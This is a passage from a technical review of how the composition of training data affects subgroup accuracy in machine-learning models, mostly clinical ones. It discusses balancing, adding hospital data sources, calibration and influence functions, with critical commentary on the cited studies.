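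Weng and colleagues also trained on one collection and tested on the other. For collapsed lung, large gaps between the sexes appeared only when the test images came from the NIH, whichever collection had supplied the training data. That suggests the cause lies in the NIH images or their labels, so changing the training set would not remove it. They found signs that the NIH collection has more wrong labels than CheXpert, but could not identify the cause of the gaps.

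Chest drains are one possible explanation. A drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so seeing one on an X-ray reveals the diagnosis. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that classifiers on both collections were more likely to miss a collapsed lung when the patient had no drain. If more women than men in one collection have a collapsed lung without a drain, the classifier will miss more of the women's cases, and adding women who already have drains will not help.

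Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, studied a different task, tracing the outlines of organs on abdominal CT scans. They compared models trained only on men with models trained only on women, and models trained only on patients under 50 with models trained only on patients over 70. The two training sets in each comparison had the same number of scans. They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with a reference outline and equals 1 for a perfect match.

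In the TotalSegmentator dataset, models trained on women scored about 6% lower on men's kidneys than models trained on men. In the AMOS dataset, models trained only on men scored 1.25% higher on women's left kidneys than models trained only on women. Similarly, in both datasets, models trained only on patients over 70 did better on the left kidneys of patients under 50 than models trained on patients under 50.

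Čevora and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how varied the training organs are rather than whose they are. In TotalSegmentator, the standard deviation of kidney volume was 80 millilitres for men and 69 for women, so the men's scans may have covered more of the range a model needs to learn. Greater variation in volume was associated with better results in that dataset, and perhaps for the kidneys in AMOS. Their explanation is a reasonable guess, but it rests on a handful of training sets that may also have differed in other ways. The researchers matched scanners and hospitals as closely as they could, but admit that isolating a single characteristic is nearly impossible.

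### When one subgroup's task is harder

When equal shares of the training data leave a gap in accuracy between groups, unequal shares may narrow it. Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, varied the ratio of men to women in steps of 10% to find the mix with the smallest gap. They used ensembles, which combine the predictions of up to 20 networks trained on the same data. The best mix for detecting lung disease on CheXpert was 40% men and 60% women. For hair colour in CelebA, it was 80% men and 20% women, in data where half of each sex was blond. The CelebA mix reduced the gap by 3.4 points and raised overall accuracy by 0.45% compared with an even split.

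Claucich and colleagues argue that this happens because the subgroup with the harder task needs more examples. In an artificial dataset, they made the task harder for women by flipping some of the women's labels. The more labels they flipped, the larger the share of women that gave the best results. In these tests, the mix with the smallest gap also gave the highest overall accuracy.

The explanation is partly circular for the real datasets, because Claucich and colleagues define the harder subgroup as the one with lower accuracy after balanced training. If a subgroup has lower accuracy at a 50% share of the training data, and its accuracy rises with its share, some share above 50% must narrow the gap. The 0.45% rise in overall accuracy does not follow from the definition, but it is small enough that it could come from choosing the best ratio after seeing the results.

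The formula of Rolf and colleagues also shows why "difficulty" is too broad a term here. A larger share of the training data will help a subgroup with a high σ, which needs more of its own cases. A subgroup with a high δ has error that its own cases cannot remove. Both do badly at a 50% share, so accuracy under balanced training does not distinguish them. The flipped labels in the artificial dataset cause the first kind of difficulty. The women's accuracy was well above what would have been possible if the test labels had been flipped too, so the flipped labels must have been only in the training data, where additional cases average them out. Claucich and colleagues warn that their measure fails if one subgroup's cases are less varied than the other's.

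### Eleven allocations for each attribute

Most of this work tested one or two attributes per dataset, which makes it hard to see why share matters for some and not for others. Alloula and colleagues tested up to ten. They used four classification tasks:

- odd or even digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals that they coloured red or green;
- fluid around the lungs in MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays;
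- malignant or benign skin lesions in HAM10000;
- toxic or harmless comments in Civil Comments.

In each case they first trained a model on a random part of the data, then fine-tuned it, or continued its training, on further examples. For each attribute they built 11 fine-tuning sets of the same size, with one subgroup's share rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They ran the fine-tuning nine times for every set, using three starting models and three random draws of the data.

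They fitted a straight line relating each subgroup's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, to its share of the fine-tuning data. A slope of 0.10 means that balanced accuracy is about 10 percentage points higher when all the fine-tuning data come from the subgroup than when none do. Slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. The table shows some of these slopes, averaged over an attribute's two subgroups, for fine-tuning the whole network and for fine-tuning only the last layer, which turns the network's internal description of a case into a decision.

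| Dataset | Attribute | Slope, whole network | Slope, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Frontal or side view | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Portable or fixed scanner | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Sex | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| MIMIC-CXR | White or non-white | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Random split | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| HAM10000 | Source of the images | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| HAM10000 | Sex | 0.058 | 0.004 |
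| HAM10000 | Random split | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| Civil Comments | Mentions sexual orientation | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| Civil Comments | Mentions race | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| Civil Comments | Random split | 0.008 | −0.001 |

The random splits are a control. They divide the data into two arbitrary groups, so the true slope is zero and any other estimate is due to chance. On HAM10000 and Civil Comments, chance moved the estimate by about 0.01 when training updated the whole network. The slopes for sex and race on the chest X-rays are too small to distinguish from zero. But sex had a slope of 0.058 on the skin images, so demographic shares can matter.

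Alloula and colleagues then tested three common explanations for why a subgroup benefits from a larger share: it was scarce in the original training data, the original model did badly on it, or its labels are very unevenly divided between positive and negative. None of these held on all three real datasets, and none held on HAM10000. Scarcity was not a statistically significant predictor on any dataset. Poor initial accuracy predicted a larger benefit on MIMIC-CXR (correlation 0.52) and Civil Comments (0.93). Label imbalance was closely related to the response only on Civil Comments (−0.95). Because Civil Comments has only 12 subgroups, its results cannot show whether initial accuracy or label imbalance was responsible.

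### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues propose the latent separation hypothesis, which says that the further apart two subgroups lie in a model's latent representation, the more their shares of the training data matter. A case's latent representation is the list of numbers that a neural network has turned it into before the last layer. In their chest X-ray model, the list has 1,024 numbers. If ill men and ill women produce similar lists, and healthy men and healthy women do too, then what the last layer learns from men should also work for women. If the lists differ, the model needs examples of both.

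They measure the separation by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = largest value of |P(S) − Q(S)| over all regions S

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For example, if 30% of ill men and 25% of ill women have representations in a certain region, and no region shows a bigger difference, the distance between ill men and ill women is 0.05. Comparing people with the same true label keeps differences in base rate from affecting the measure.

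Their main theorem applies when the representation stays fixed and only the last layer changes. If the distance between the subgroups is at most ε for each label, then for any two versions of the last layer

|change in accuracy on a subgroup| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|

where accuracy means balanced accuracy. The proof has three steps:

1. For a given label, the overall distribution of representations is a mixture of the two subgroups' distributions. It cannot be further from either of them than they are from each other, so each subgroup is within ε of the whole.
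2. The last layer gives the right answer for that label in some region of the representation. A subgroup's accuracy is its probability of falling in the region, so it is within ε of the accuracy for everyone.
3. This is true before and after retraining. In the worst case the subgroup starts ε below the overall figure and ends ε above it, or the reverse, and the change in the overall figure comes on top.

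Suppose the distance ε is 0.05 and overall accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.81. The subgroup's accuracy is between 0.75 and 0.85 before the rise and between 0.76 and 0.86 after it, so it can change by at most 0.11. The first step of the proof gives a tighter limit for large subgroups. If a subgroup supplies half the test cases with each label, its distance from the whole is at most ε/2, or 0.025, and the limit falls to 0.06.

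The proof holds however the two last layers came to differ, so the limit applies to any change in the training data, not just to a change in allocation. The same reasoning also limits the performance gap itself, because within a single model two subgroups separated by at most ε cannot differ in balanced accuracy by more than ε. The theorem guarantees that allocation matters little only when separation is low, so it cannot explain a large gap that fails to respond to balancing, as Weng and colleagues found for collapsed lung. A 12-point gap in balanced accuracy implies that the subgroups are separated by at least 0.12, and the theorem would then allow a change of 24 points or more.

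The measured distances also aren't exactly those in the theorem, because Alloula and colleagues estimate the distance separately for each number in the representation and take the average. This average can be too low, since two groups can look alike on each number separately but differ in how the numbers combine. Small samples push the estimate up. On HAM10000, even the random split had a distance above 0.25, which makes the limit there greater than 0.5 and practically useless.

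### Testing the hypothesis

The theorem sets a limit, while the hypothesis claims that the separation between groups predicts how much their allocation matters. The coloured digits give the cleanest test of that claim. A model can tell odd from even without using colour, but it has to recognise the digit, and it can't learn that 7 is odd if it never sees a 7. The distance between low digits (those below 5) and high digits was 0.17. The distance between red and green digits was about half that, close to the distance for a random split. As predicted, accuracy on low or high digits fell sharply when their allocation approached zero, while accuracy on red or green digits hardly changed. Both pairs of groups had the same size, base rate and initial accuracy, so none of the older explanations could have predicted the difference.

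On the three real datasets, separation was significantly correlated with sensitivity to allocation when Alloula and colleagues updated only the last layer. The correlation remained when they fine-tuned the whole network or trained it from scratch, although it ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. With only 5 to 11 attributes per dataset, a correlation of 0.33 could easily be due to chance, but one of 0.93 is unlikely to be.

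They also tried the method on two general-purpose radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. In both, the type of view and the scanning procedure separated patients more than age, ethnicity or sex did. As predicted, balancing by view or procedure helped, and balancing by sex or race did not. Mean subgroup accuracy rose by roughly 2 to 3 points, but the reported figures differ. The gain for both models is about 3 points in the paper's text and 0.02, or 2 points, in the main figure's caption. Captions in the appendix give slightly over 3 points for RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2 and about 3 for CheXagent under a different method of fine-tuning.

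Straight-line slopes could not have predicted this gain. If both subgroups have the same slope, moving cases from one to the other raises one accuracy as much as it lowers the other, so the mean stays the same. Balancing improves the mean only if accuracy falls faster as a subgroup becomes rarer. Alloula and colleagues found that slopes were about twice as steep in the lowest and highest tenths of the range. Balancing should therefore help most when a subgroup is almost absent, and less in an archive like MIMIC-CXR, where 35% of the images are already side views.

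Separation and sensitivity could be correlated without one causing the other, because some attributes might change what a disease looks like and so produce both. To test for a causal effect, Alloula and colleagues trained a chest X-ray model with a penalty that pulled together the average representations of frontal and side views with the same label. They then measured sensitivity for five attributes.

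| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Latent separation | 0.995 | 0.87 |
| Slope of accuracy against allocation | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Overall accuracy | 79.4% | 73.7% |

The slope disappeared, as the hypothesis predicts, and with a standard deviation of 0.002 this is unlikely to be chance. But separation fell by only about 13%, and it is odd that such a small reduction removed the whole effect. At a distance of 0.87, the theorem still places no limit on the change. The penalty also lowered overall accuracy by 5.7 points, and a model that has lost useful information may respond less to any change in its training data, regardless of the separation. A fair control would be a penalty that lowers accuracy by the same amount without changing the separation. Alloula and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, which seems right. Latent separation is a promising way to decide which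 attributes to balance first, but its role as a cause is unproven.

### Balancing the attribute and the label together

In the coloured digits, colour was unrelated to the answer. The result would probably have been different if most red digits had been odd, because changing a subgroup's share does not remove such a correlation. In MIMIC-CXR, 35% of patients imaged on portable scanners have fluid around the lungs, compared with 11% of those imaged on fixed ones. These rates stay roughly the same whether portable images make up a tenth of the training set or half.

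Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, study joint balancing, which makes the attribute and the label independent. Each case receives the weight

P(label) × P(attribute) / P(label and attribute)

With the CelebA counts from Idrissi and colleagues, each blond man would count about 7.3 times and each blond woman about 0.6 times, and both sexes would then be 15% blond.

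Whether this works depends on how the data arose. Schrouff and colleagues divide the input into a core part, which is related to the label but has no causal connection with the attribute, and everything else. They prove that a model trained on the balanced data will rely only on the core, and will do equally well however strongly the attribute and the label are correlated later, if two conditions hold in the original data:

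- within each subgroup, the rest of the input is unrelated to the label and the core;
- among cases with the same label, the core looks the same in both subgroups.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They usually hold when the label determines the input, as a digit determines the shape on the page, and the correlation with the attribute is purely accidental. Schrouff and colleagues tried joint balancing on one task that meets the conditions and three that do not, using test data with no correlation between attribute and label.

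| Task | Conditions hold | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a misleading colour | Yes | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Reviews with misleading word endings | No | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Digits with a second misleading mark | No | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits whose colour depends on both label and attribute | No | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Joint balancing more than doubled worst-group accuracy on the first task, from 38.0% without balancing. Schrouff and colleagues could recover the colour from the unbalanced model's internal representation 99.6% of the time, but only at chance level from the balanced model's. Latent separation therefore depends partly on the training data, and a low value in one model may not carry over to another.

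Balancing fails on the reviews for a less obvious reason. The task is to predict whether readers found a review helpful, so the text helps determine the label. A hidden cause affects both the label and the misleading word endings. Among helpful reviews, those that the hidden cause made likely to be rated helpful needed less merit in their text. The text and the endings are therefore related among reviews with the same label, and balancing by label and attribute builds this relation into the training data. Balancing still did better on the worst group than equalising the labels alone, which gave 9.2%, but accuracy on data like the model's own training data fell from 65.8% to 57.4%.

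Developers rarely know the causal structure of their data, so Schrouff and colleagues show how to narrow down why balancing falls short. On CelebA, joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still far below the overall accuracy of 83.9%. Starting from a network pretrained on other images improved accuracy but did not clearly reduce the difference in error rates between the sexes, which made a poor representation a less likely cause. They then trained on the unbalanced data with a penalty that forced predictions to be independent of sex among people with the same hair colour, and worst-group accuracy dropped to 14.6%. In their experiments with digits, a similar penalty had helped when the colour depended on both label and attribute, but had done harm when there was a second misleading mark. They conclude that another attribute is probably correlated with hair colour in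 CelebA, although they found no strong candidate among the recorded attributes.

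## Experiments that add or withhold whole data sources

The experiments on group shares used data that the researchers already had. A hospital that wants more training data has often used up its own records, so the extra cases come from another hospital, region or collection. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) say that two common reasons for looking elsewhere are having too few cases of the disease and having too few patients from some subgroup. Adding outside data also introduces distribution shift, because the sources differ in their inputs, their labels or the relation between them. More cases reduce variance, but the shift can add error. This may be why Rolf and colleagues got better results when they left out the largest skin-image study. Comparing accuracy before and after an addition shows only the combined effect.

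### How two hospitals can differ

*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared intensive-care records from Dresden with MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. One feature was the share of oxygen in the air a patient breathes. Dresden probably recorded room air (21% oxygen) for patients who were not on a ventilator, which pulled its average well below Boston's. Models trained on the Boston data associated low values with a higher risk of death, while models trained on the Dresden data associated them with a lower risk. A simple model trained on both datasets can only fit a compromise between these opposite relations.

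Bohlen and colleagues then measured when outside data stops helping. They trained models to predict death using between 250 and 16,000 Dresden patients, with and without 55,832 Boston patients added. Logistic regression did better without the Boston patients once it had about 500 Dresden patients. A model that adds up a separate curve for each feature needed about 1,250, and a large ensemble of decision trees needed about 4,250. The bias-variance decomposition would suggest this pattern, since flexible models have more variance to reduce. But the scores cover all patients together. A subgroup that makes up 5% of patients has only 25 patients among the first 500, so outside data might still help that subgroup after it stops improving the overall score.

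Shen and colleagues describe the trade-off with a simple formula. Suppose a hospital has n₁ cases of its own, at distance d₁ from the patients the model will serve, and fills the training set up to n cases from a source at distance d₂. If distances simply average, then

distance of the training set = (n₁/n)d₁ + (1 − n₁/n)d₂

If a training set has 500 local cases at distance 0 from the target and 1,500 outside cases at distance 0.2, its overall distance is the weighted average, 0.15. Standard distance measures do not combine this simply, but Shen and colleagues prove that adding a source far enough from the target still moves the training set away from it.

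Pooling data from many hospitals has given more encouraging results. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, used eICU, a database covering 208 American hospitals, and found that one model trained across hospitals transferred well to others, even compared with a model retrained on the local data. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, trained on three of four intensive-care databases and tested on the fourth, withholding each in turn. The pooled models usually ranked patients about as well as the best model trained on a single outside database. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that with many hospitals in the training data, at least one will probably resemble any new hospital.

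However, the pooled models often overestimated the risks, which a model can do even when it ranks patients correctly. The overestimates are easy to understand for deaths, because the death rate ranged from 5.5% of eligible patients in eICU to 15.8% in the Dutch database.

### When the hospital gives away the diagnosis

Adding training data from another hospital can lower a model's worst-group accuracy even if the model will also be used at that hospital. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on one chest X-ray collection, added a second, and tested on patients from both. With four collections and nine labels, they had 108 combinations of original collection, added collection and label. The groups were the ill and the healthy patients at each hospital. Adding the second collection lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the combinations (43%), and in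 51% of them when the combined training set was trimmed to the size of the original.

Their explanation is a misleading correlation that exists only in the combined data. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the MIMIC-CXR images but only 1.3% of the NIH images. In a training set that combines the two, recognising the hospital therefore helps a model predict pneumonia, although it does not help tell ill patients from healthy ones within either hospital. The hospital is also easy to recognise, since a network given only a central patch of 8 by 8 pixels could tell images in MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert from images in the other two collections with 99.6% accuracy.

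A classifier that uses this shortcut should improve on ill patients at the hospital where the disease is common and on healthy patients at the hospital where it is rare, and get worse on everyone else. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 settings where worst-group accuracy fell. For most diseases, the results were also worse the rarer the disease was in the added collection. This second finding is weaker evidence, because a classifier trained on a smaller share of ill patients may flag fewer people at both hospitals. However, that explanation does not fit the 37 settings, because flagging fewer people would make the classifier more accurate on healthy patients at both hospitals.

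They then removed healthy patients from one collection until the disease was equally common in both. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 settings, which supports their explanation, but only 33 of the balanced sets did better than data from a single hospital. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the 61 settings where the second hospital had helped, probably because it discarded data. None of the groups here is demographic, but a subgroup treated mainly at one hospital would be exposed to the same shortcut.

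How the data are combined can also matter. In federated learning, participants such as hospitals train a shared model without exchanging their records. *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* (Chang and Shokri, 2023) found that bias against under-represented groups can spread from a few participants to all the others. The shared model was more biased than one trained centrally on the same data.

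### Choosing a source by similarity

If distribution shift is what hurts performance, developers should do best by adding data from the sources most like their own. Shen and colleagues tested this with models that predict death, using 1,500 training cases and 400 test cases from each of 12 hospitals in the eICU database. Adding data from hospital 443 (the numbers are database codes) raised AUROC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

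To measure similarity, they trained a second classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart. Their score is the classifier's average predicted probability that a patient from the outside hospital came from there. It is about 0.5 if the hospitals are indistinguishable and close to 1 if they are very different. The score's main advantage is that developers can compute it before training the model they want.

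The score's correlation with the change in AUROC was −0.30, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation. That correlation also comes from training on one hospital's data and testing on another's, not from combining their data for training. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised AUROC at hospital 199 from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

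Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pooling*, give a theoretical argument for a similar rule. They prove that when developers pool all their sources, one sufficiently unusual source can move the average of the training data far from the target. They therefore admit a source only if its average lies within a set distance of a centre that they keep updating. Neither their theory nor the correlation of −0.30 concerns subgroups.

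Shen and colleagues found that adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy at hospital 443 from 58.3% to 83.3%, but lowered it at hospital 199 from 75% to 50%. They suspect that small samples explain the difference, and the patient numbers support this. Hospital 199's patients are 96% White, so a random test set of 400 would include about seven Black patients and eight in the category "Other". In a group of eight, two more wrong predictions would lower accuracy from 75% to 50%.

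### Adding one hospital at a time

Shen and Chen returned to the same 12 hospitals with Erin Tan in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, this time with subgroups as the main subject. They trained a baseline model for each hospital on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 others. They then tried two kinds of addition:

- A whole-source addition brings in 1,000 patients from another hospital.
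- A subgroup-only addition brings in just one ethnic group from another hospital, up to 1,000 patients and usually far fewer.

As a control, they also trained on 2,000 patients from the target hospital itself, the same total as in a whole-source addition.

The effects differed between subgroups. At hospital 458, adding any source raised the logistic regression's accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost every addition lowered it for patients in the category "Other". At hospital 420, additions raised accuracy overall and for White patients, but accuracy for Black patients and those in the "Other" category sometimes fell sharply. This happened even when the extra patients came from hospital 420 itself, so distribution shift cannot fully explain the drops.

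The researchers then tested three rules for choosing a source:

- Add the source with the largest share of patients from the subgroup.
- Add the source with the largest number of them.
- Add the source whose patients from the subgroup are most similar to the target hospital's.

None of the three rules predicted the change in a subgroup's accuracy for a logistic regression, and the results for an ensemble of decision trees were much the same. All three predicted the change for Black patients with a neural network designed for sequences, but the researchers discount this because it did not recur for other subgroups or models. That seems reasonable, although the rules might still work for some models.

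The failures are also weaker evidence against the rules than they look, because noisy measurements of accuracy hide real correlations and many of the subgroup-only additions were small. Hospital 338, for example, has only 41 Black patients, and adding all of them to a training set of 1,000 could hardly change much. The results still show that none of the rules is dependable at this scale, where many hospitals have to choose.

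A second set of experiments used MIMIC-IV, with elective, emergency and urgent admissions as three separate sources. Its subgroup results are hard to use. The largest change, a 4.2-point fall when emergency patients were added to the urgent ones, is listed under Black patients in one table and under Asian patients in another. The listed changes in accuracy are also identical whether a whole source or only a subgroup was added, although the two should have produced different models. The urgent source contains 746 patients, too few for 1,000 training cases and 400 test cases.

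### Mean discrepancy

Having found that demographic shares did not help, the researchers turned to base rates. They define a model's mean discrepancy on a subgroup as the difference between the share of cases it labels positive and the share that are positive:

mean discrepancy = |predicted positives − true positives in the data| / number of cases

(Here "true positives in the data" means all the people who have the outcome, whether or not the model finds them.)

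Mean discrepancy limits accuracy. Let F be the number of false alarms, M the number of missed positives and n the number of cases. Each false alarm adds one to the count of predicted positives and each miss takes one away, so the two kinds of error cancel in the discrepancy but add up in the error rate:

mean discrepancy = |F − M|/n

error rate = (F + M)/n

The difference between two counts can never exceed their sum, so the discrepancy is at most the error rate, and

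accuracy ≤ 1 − mean discrepancy

Suppose 30 of 100 patients have the outcome and the model predicts it for 45. The discrepancy is 0.15, so accuracy cannot be above 85%. The model reaches 85% if it finds all 30 and raises 15 false alarms. If it finds only 20 and raises 25 false alarms, it still predicts 45 positives, but its accuracy is 65%. Even a discrepancy of zero does not guarantee high accuracy, because a model that flags 30 patients who all lack the outcome has zero discrepancy but is only 40% accurate.

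This measure is used because a model trained mostly on people outside a subgroup may learn the wrong base rate for it. Adding a source can move the predicted rate closer to the correct one or further from it. The pooled models that overestimated risk in Rockenschaub and colleagues' experiments had a similar problem.

Across the eICU hospitals, subgroups with a larger discrepancy had lower accuracy. Adding a source that reduced a minority subgroup's discrepancy also tended to raise its accuracy. The researchers therefore propose adding the source that reduces the subgroup's discrepancy most.

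### Is discrepancy an explanation?

The correlation is partly built into the definitions. Because F + M equals |F − M| plus twice the smaller of the two counts,

accuracy = 1 − mean discrepancy − 2 × (smaller of F and M)/n

Discrepancy is thus part of the error it is supposed to explain, so the two are likely to be correlated.

The discrepancy and the error rate are nearly the same when the outcome is rare and the subgroup is small. Shen and colleagues report that at most of these hospitals, between 5% and 10% of patients died. Suppose two of 28 patients in a subgroup die and the model flags nobody. With two misses and no false alarms, the discrepancy and the error rate are both 7.1%. If an added source leads the model to flag one of the two, both fall to 3.6%. Comparing the two measures can't show why the model improved. The new source may have corrected the base rate, or it may have helped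 the model distinguish patients who die from those who survive.

The proposed rule also saves no work. To compute the discrepancy for a source, developers must already have trained a model with that source and have labelled test cases from the subgroup, and at that point they can measure accuracy directly. The similarity score predicts poorly, but developers can compute it before training with the source.

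A more useful experiment would start from base rates known in advance. If the current model predicts too few deaths in a subgroup, developers could add a source where more patients die and check whether accuracy rises. Shen and colleagues compared hospitals' death rates and found no significant relation with the change in AUROC. But AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so their comparison doesn't settle whether adding such a source would correct predictions that are too low.

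Changing the cutoff above which the model predicts a death would be a stronger test, because it alters the number of predicted positives without adding data. If discrepancy is the main obstacle, setting a separate cutoff for each subgroup should work about as well as adding the best new source. If adding the source still works better, it must have improved the model's ranking.

The AUROC results are weak evidence that ranking matters. At hospital 167, every addition raised AUROC overall but lowered it for Black patients, which a wrong base rate alone cannot explain. However, the sample is very small. Black patients make up 7% of the hospital's patients, or about 28 of 400 test cases, and perhaps two or three of them died.

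### Calibration compared with choosing a source

Calibration is another way to correct predicted risks. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk have the outcome. The researchers used isotonic regression, which learns a curve that maps the model's original risks to corrected ones. The curve never slopes downwards, so it cannot reverse the order of two patients. It therefore affects accuracy much as moving the cutoff for everyone would.

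They fitted the curve to 200 more patients and compared accuracy after the best, median and worst additions of a whole source. The table shows average changes in percentage points.

| Subgroup | Calibrated | Best source | Median source | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | No | +4.2 ± 1.6 | +0.6 ± 2.6 | −4.1 ± 2.8 |
| Black | Yes | +3.4 ± 0.9 | +1.5 ± 1.1 | −5.9 ± 4.3 |
| Other | No | +6.1 ± 2.2 | +1.2 ± 3.2 | −3.4 ± 2.8 |
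| Other | Yes | +8.7 ± 1.3 | +0.1 ± 1.7 | −13.0 ± 4.4 |
| White | No | +2.3 ± 0.3 | +0.7 ± 0.9 | −3.4 ± 2.7 |
| White | Yes | +2.8 ± 0.1 | +2.2 ± 0.1 | +1.2 ± 0.4 |

*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* concludes that combining calibration with data selection gives the highest best-case results on average, and also better worst-case results. However, the worst case improved only for White patients. Calibration made it worse for Black patients, and for the category "Other" it increased the worst-case loss from 3.4 points to 13.

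The way the researchers fitted the curve may explain this. They used one curve for all patients, and 11 of the 12 hospitals have a White majority, so the curve mainly corrects errors on White patients. The 200 patients also came from the same mixture of hospitals as the training data, so the curve fits that mixture's base rate, which may differ from the target hospital's. A natural next step would be to calibrate on patients from the target hospital alone, although a separate curve for each subgroup would need far more than 200 patients.

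The researchers also conclude that choosing a good source matters more than calibration. Their main comparison favours selection because it sets the best source without calibration against the worst source with it. It is fairer to start with the median source and make one change at a time. Calibration gains 0.9 points for Black patients and 1.5 for White patients, but loses 1.1 for the category "Other". Replacing the median source with the best one gains 3.6, 1.6 and 4.9 points respectively, so selection still gains more for each group, though only slightly for White patients.

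### The best of many noisy results

Even the fairer comparison overstates the benefit of selecting a source, because the researchers chose the best source using the same test results they report. Some sources score well on a particular test set by luck, and picking the highest score favours them.

The effect can be large in small subgroups. With 28 test patients, one patient moves accuracy by 3.6 points, and at an accuracy of 90% the standard error is 5.7 points. The researchers averaged over five folds (repeated splits of the data), which reduces this error to the extent that the folds test different patients. If none of the 11 other hospitals had a real effect on a subgroup, and chance gave each measured change a standard deviation of 2.6 points, the best of the 11 would show an average gain of about 4 points and the worst an average loss of about 4. The uncalibrated figures for Black patients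 are close to these, at +4.2 and −4.1.

This doesn't prove that the differences between sources are due to chance, since the 2.6 points are an assumption. The results for White patients are harder to attribute to chance, because most hospitals had hundreds of test cases for them. But for the smaller subgroups, the table doesn't show that choosing the "best" source would produce the same gain in new patients.

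A baseline model that does well or badly by chance can also mislead. The category "Other" makes up 5% of hospital 458, or about 21 of 400 test cases. If the baseline model happened to do well on those patients, nearly every retrained model would look worse, whatever source it used. A fall in performance after almost every addition is therefore much weaker evidence than the same result from 11 independent experiments would be. The same may be true of hospitals where nearly every addition seemed to help.

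Training on more of the target hospital's own patients usually raised accuracy but was seldom the best option. The comparison included 11 outside hospitals and only one local option, so an outside hospital could often come first even if outside data were generally no better than local data.

Using one test set to choose the source and another to measure its effect would remove most of this problem. Several hospitals have enough patients to do this. Hospital 264 has 3,745 patients, of whom 7% are Black. After setting aside 1,000 patients for training, the researchers could have tested on about 190 Black patients instead of 28.

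## Estimating the effect of single training examples and removing the harmful ones

Shen and colleagues had 11 outside hospitals to choose from, so they could retrain a model for each one. Retraining for each training example is rarely feasible. A set of 50,000 images would need 50,000 further training runs, and many times more to average out the randomness of training. Researchers therefore estimate what retraining would do. They can then drop the examples that seem to harm a subgroup with poor accuracy, retrain once and see whether its accuracy rises.

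### Deriving the influence function

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) traces the idea to robust statistics in the 1970s and its use in deep learning to Koh and Liang in 2017. The derivation uses the model's loss, a smooth penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions, instead of its accuracy because accuracy changes in jumps.

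Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss on training example i. Training finds the values θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n examples. Now give example i a small extra weight ε. At the new minimum, the gradient (the list of slopes, one for each parameter) is zero:

(1/n) Σⱼ ∇ℓⱼ(θ) + ε∇ℓᵢ(θ) = 0

As ε changes, the minimum moves so that this equation still holds. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives

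H(dθ/dε) + ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing the example means setting ε to −1/n. If L_B is subgroup B's average loss on held-out cases, the chain rule gives

estimated change in L_B = (1/n) ∇L_B(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)

A positive result means that B's loss would rise without the example, so the example helps B. Each factor has its own role:

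- ∇ℓᵢ is the example's pull on the parameters. It is close to zero if the model already fits the example well.
- H⁻¹ converts a change in pull into a movement of the parameters. Where the training loss curves steeply, the other examples hold the parameters in place. Where it is nearly flat, a small change in pull moves them a long way.
- ∇L_B measures how B's loss responds to that movement.

Using L_B − L_A in place of L_B gives the estimated effect on the gap in loss. *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) points out that H⁻¹∇L_B is the same for every training example, so developers can compute it once and then need only one dot product per example.

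In an invented example, a model predicts the same number for everyone, the mean of its ten training outcomes. Four of the outcomes are 9, four are 2 and two are 3, so it predicts 5. Everyone in subgroup B has an outcome of 3. If the loss is half the squared error, B's loss is 2, its gradient is 5 − 3 = 2, and H is 1. A training example with outcome 9 has gradient 5 − 9 = −4. The estimated change in B's loss from removing it is (1/10) × 2 × (−4) = −0.80. Actually removing it lowers the mean to 4.56 and reduces B's loss by 0.79.

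### Why the effects of many examples do not add up

A repair usually removes many examples, and the standard estimate of a set's effect is the sum of the estimates for its members. In the invented case, this works for removing one or two of the 9s but fails when more are removed.

| Number of 9s removed | Sum of influences | Sum with interaction term | True change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.72 | −0.79 |
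| 2 | −1.60 | −1.28 | −1.50 |
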